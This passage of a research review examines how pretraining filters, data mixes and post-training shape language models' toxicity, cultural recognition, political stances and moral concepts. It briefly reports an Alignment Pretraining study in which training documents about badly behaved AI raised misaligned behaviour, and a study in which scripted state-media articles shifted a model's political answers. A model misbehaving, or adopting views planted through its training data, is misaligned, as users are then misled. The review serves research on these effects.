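Quality filtering raised most question-answering scores but also made the models' output more toxic. This may be partly because books score high on quality and contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources. The increase in toxicity also fits the earlier audit in which quality filters kept a larger share of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. But output also became more toxic when Longpre and colleagues removed the highest-quality text instead, so books can't be the whole explanation.

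These runs are good evidence that a filter alone can change how a model treats people, at least in English and before post-training. They are weaker evidence about opinions or norms, because toxicity was the only behaviour of this kind measured. Perspective also both selected the training text and scored much of the output. If it misclassifies slang as abuse, a model that has learned less slang will get lower toxicity scores even if it treats people no better.

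### English-only filtering in image models

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) is a cleaner experiment on culture, using models that match images with captions. The researchers trained models on three versions of a web collection: image-caption pairs in English only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs during training, and the researchers trained three models on each version to check that differences weren't due to chance.

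| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages, from Swahili to Turkish | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet (standard object recognition) | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding the right caption) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

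English-only filtering lowered scores on the three geographically diverse tests and raised them on ImageNet and COCO, whose images come mostly from Western countries. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would keep the filter. One English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. The filter also widened the gap in how well models recognised items from rich and poor households. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of items in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 points for the models trained on translated captions.

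The translated captions did best on the diverse tests, so the benefit can't have come from the foreign wording. It probably came from training on pictures of more places, though translation also helped because the test labels were in English. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a filter removes slang but keeps formal text from the same country, and it measured image recognition rather than values.

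Pouget and colleagues also switched some models from one version of the data to another during training. A model trained on translated global data, then on English-only data for the last sixth of training, scored 45.9% on landmarks. It kept a little over a third of its advantage over the English-only models.

In the opposite direction, an English-only model reached 46.2% when it switched to global data for the last sixth of training, and 49.2% when it switched for the last third, almost the same as training on global data throughout. The researchers emphasise that a short period of global training doesn't close the gap, but judging by their figures, a longer one nearly does, at least for landmarks.

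### Adding text instead of removing it

Other experiments do the reverse of filtering by adding a kind of text and measuring what changes. They test the third premise, that the mix of pretraining text shapes a model's values.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous English forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output.

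The order changed when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by finding the internal activity associated with it and shifting that activity while the model writes. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained on none, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan text grew too large. This is probably because a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. A filter can therefore have opposite effects on a base model and on the finished product.

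4chan is both informal and hostile, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Training on friendly forum posts might not make a model more toxic.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured something closer to values. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. But these documents described the same behaviour that the tests measured, while informal text such as a forum thread about a family quarrel is much less directly related to how a chatbot should give advice.

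The best causal evidence outside English concerns politics in China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had seen little Chinese, with one of three sets of Chinese documents:

1. News articles that the government had scripted.
2. Other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date.
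3. Random pages from the Chinese part of the web corpus CulturaX, excluding anything in the first two sets.

Every version received the same standard post-training in English, then answered 144 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Because the second set covered the same events, the difference must come from how the scripted articles presented them.

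The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

This is strong evidence that pretraining text can change the opinions a model expresses, and that English post-training doesn't necessarily erase the change. The effect may be larger than in a normal training run, because the model read the articles at the end of pretraining and had little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but say they can't tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

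The text that shifted the model was edited news, which many quality filters favour. A filter that kept such articles and dropped forum threads could make a model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, though nobody has tested this. Blocking official websites would do little to prevent such a shift. The researchers found 3.1 million CulturaX documents containing text that matched state-coordinated articles, and only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites.

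### The correlation of 0.88

Correlational studies compare a model's training data with its outputs, without changing either. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

They used language models to label sampled English documents as supporting or opposing eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. The stance of a dataset on each issue is:

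stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A dataset with 700 supporting documents and 300 opposing ones has a stance of 0.4. The researchers measured the models' stances by giving each model 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 versions, and running each version 30 times.

Across the eight issues, the stances in the data and in the models had an average correlation of 0.88. Issues that the documents mostly supported were usually ones that the models supported too. The average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset:

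| Model | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Main pretraining data | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, base | Later, more filtered pretraining data | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, after learning from example answers | Example answers | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3, final | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

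Five of the seven pairings involve OLMo 3, so the average describes three model families rather than seven independent cases. Each correlation is also computed from only eight data points. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the result for Pythia isn't statistically significant.

The bigger problem is that the datasets are so similar. Ceron and colleagues chose model families whose training data didn't overlap, but the datasets still draw heavily on the English web. The average correlation between the stances in the four pretraining datasets was 0.96, so Falcon 2's opinions would probably match the stances in the Pile almost as well as those in its own training data. To show that a model's opinions follow its own corpus, researchers would need corpora whose stances differ more.

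The similarity is also evidence against a strong effect of filtering on political opinions in English. OLMo 3's later pretraining data was filtered more than its main data, yet the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents hardly changed, from 1.77 to 1.66. The researchers conclude that curation mostly preserves the direction of a corpus's stances, though it can change their strength. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, had roughly twice as strong a stance on economic policy as the OLMo 3 data. But both had also been filtered to some extent, so the comparison doesn't show how much the first filters changed.

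### Whether post-training sets a model's values

If post-training determines what a model says about moral and political questions, changes to pretraining filters may hardly matter to users. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for this objection. The study tracked how four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answered 550 English questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance as supportive, opposed or neutral.

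The first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers, quickly changed the model's stances. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Each shift was toward the dataset's most common stance. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

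The next stage trains a model to prefer some answers over others. Bhatia and colleagues report that it usually changed stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in two common datasets differed mainly in style. Their figures include some large exceptions, such as a 27-point rise in support on climate change with one of three training methods. When they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides, training could change stances much more.

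The experiment started from finished base models, and the researchers leave the role of pretraining to future work. The experiment shows that post-training can change a model's stances a great deal, but it doesn't show that two models with different pretraining would end up with the same stances.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside models before and after post-training. They used a theory from psychology that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The method has three main steps:

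1. Give a model short scenarios about one foundation, such as loyalty, and record its internal activity.
2. Subtract its average activity for other scenarios. The result is a direction associated with loyalty.
3. Check whether Reddit posts that people labelled as being about loyalty score higher in that direction than other posts.

The researchers compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Every base model separated all five moral foundations, though the weakest separations were only a little better than chance. Post-training changed this pattern differently in each model family. It made care more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

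When Yu and colleagues strengthened one of these directions, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly. The moral concepts therefore influence the models' answers as well as how they label text. But being able to distinguish loyalty from fairness is different from giving more weight to one of them.

In the study, models from developers in different countries, with different training data, all learned the five distinctions and could apply them to informal English posts. The study didn't compare filters, but ordinary filtering evidently leaves enough text for a model to learn basic moral concepts. Filtering could still affect which concern a model prioritizes when two conflict.

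The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Bhatia and colleagues gave different post-training to the same base models, while Waight and colleagues gave the same post-training to models with different pretraining. Both changes affected the models' answers. Neither experiment can show which stage matters more, since that depends on how much a developer changes at each stage.

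Longpre and colleagues compared the effects of pretraining and later, task-specific training directly, though on knowledge rather than values. They tested models on news, tweets and scientific text from different years. Performance fell by an average of 2.8 points for each year between the test text and the text used in task-specific training. Each year between the test text and the pretraining text lowered it by 0.4 points, about a seventh as much, even when the task-specific training used text from the same year as the test.

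The effects of filtering are most likely to survive post-training on subjects that it rarely covers. Developers probably include many English examples about abortion and very few Egyptian Arabic examples about who should mediate an inheritance dispute. The *Culture Funnel* study also found that post-training data contains far less cultural content than web text. But general habits can spread to subjects that the examples don't cover. A model that learns to give balanced answers about American politics may also give them about Egyptian families.

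### How much a small share of text can matter

Informal text in a given language may be only a small part of a corpus to begin with. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of removing small sources by leaving out parts of the Pile one at a time:

| Source removed | Share of the data | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
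| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% |

Removing the social text barely changed the average, while removing Wikipedia, which made up only slightly more of the data, changed it about ten times as much, so a source's size is a poor predictor of its influence. However, each result comes from a single training run, and one of the three toxicity tests had a margin of error of about 15% of its score, so the Wikipedia result could be partly noise.

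A source can also be rare overall but common on one subject. Text matching Chinese state-coordinated media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. The same could be true of informal text. Suppose it makes up 7% of a corpus but 60% of the text about quarrels between siblings. The invented quality filter from the start of the report, which was almost three times as likely to keep other documents as informal ones, would cut that share to about 34%. What a model learned about sibling quarrels would then come mostly from formal text, even though the corpus as a whole had hardly changed.

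Rarity may also affect how well a model separates one idea from another. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent 12 patterns using only four dimensions, so that some patterns had to share space. They measured the overlap between patterns by their directions inside the network:

entanglement of a pattern = its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other pattern

An entanglement of 0 means that a pattern has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares one completely. Rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added examples.

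If large models behave similarly, a filter that removes most examples of a local norm might leave the model with a less distinct representation of it. The model could then confuse an uncle's mediation with legal arbitration, for example, and this might be hard to correct in post-training. The 4chan experiment provides some support, because models trained on more abuse represented it more distinctly. But a four-dimensional network is much simpler than a commercial model, and no one has run this test on cultural norms.

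A small amount of text probably influences a model most when it is consistent. The scripted Chinese articles repeat the same phrases and positions, which makes them easy to learn. Forum users contradict one another, so 6,400 forum threads might shift a model's opinions much less, or mainly teach it that people disagree.

### Other explanations for Western-leaning answers

Filters that remove informal text are one possible cause of the Western-leaning answers that many studies have found, but there are at least three others.

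The simplest explanation for a model's Western lean, other than filtering, is that most training text is in English. According to Longpre and colleagues, non-English text made up 7% of the training data for GPT-3 and 4% for the first Llama model. A model trained on so little non-English text could lean Western even if its developers had kept every Arabic forum post they found. Adding Arabic newspapers should help if the model has too little Arabic of any kind, but should help much less than adding forum posts if it has too little informal Arabic.

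The dominance of English is an alternative explanation to the narrower claim about informal text, but not to filtering in general, because language filters are one reason for that dominance. Training on more languages may not be enough to remove Western values, since Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that these values can persist in multilingual models.

Another explanation is that web text reflects whoever publishes openly. Waight and colleagues point out that state media often make their articles free to read, while many other publishers restrict access. Governments also censor critical posts, and changing a filter cannot restore text that a crawler never found.

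The same researchers tested commercial models in the main languages of 37 countries, each with at least 70% of its speakers in that country. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that on politics, models may lean towards whoever dominates the available text, rather than leaning Western in every language.

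Raters' preferences during post-training could also be responsible. Bhatia and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the preferred and rejected answers in the public datasets they studied rarely took different sides, though companies' private data may differ. The example answers used earlier in post-training seem a more likely source. WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's models, and models trained on them gave similarly neutral answers. The balanced answers that some Arab raters disliked in the study of advice could have the same origin.

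### What studies of other languages have measured

Several teams have varied quality filters in other languages, but they report results on benchmarks. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares filtered and unfiltered French, with further tests in German and Chinese, and finds that accuracy rises with the quality score of the text. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) finds a similar benefit for a Llama 2 model further pretrained in Romanian. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German, recommends that future work examine how quality filtering affects bias and toxicity. The CulturalBench comparison from EPFL tested cultural knowledge and did not include a model trained on unfiltered text.

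*NileChat* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it measures values in a model adapted for Egyptian and Moroccan users. The team had a language model play local characters and write texts in many genres, then trained a smaller model on those texts. On most groups of questions from the World Values Survey, the new model's answers were closer to those of Egyptians and Moroccans than the original model's. The two exceptions for Morocco included religious values.

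The improvement suggests that extra training text can bring a model's answers closer to a population's. But the team designed the characters to embody local values, so the texts may have stated those values more plainly than real conversations do. Restoring the forum posts that a filter had removed could have a weaker or different effect.

A direct test for Arabic could use four models. Two would pretrain on quality-filtered text, and two on the same amount of text with the usual share of informal writing left in. One model in each pair would then get post-training in English and the other in Arabic. Comparing the four would separate the filter's effect from that of post-training, and show whether Arabic post-training cancels the filter's effect.

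Developers may soon have reason to train on less filtered text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce, using no filter works best. That finding concerns performance, but researchers could compare the values of models trained this way with those of models trained on filtered text.
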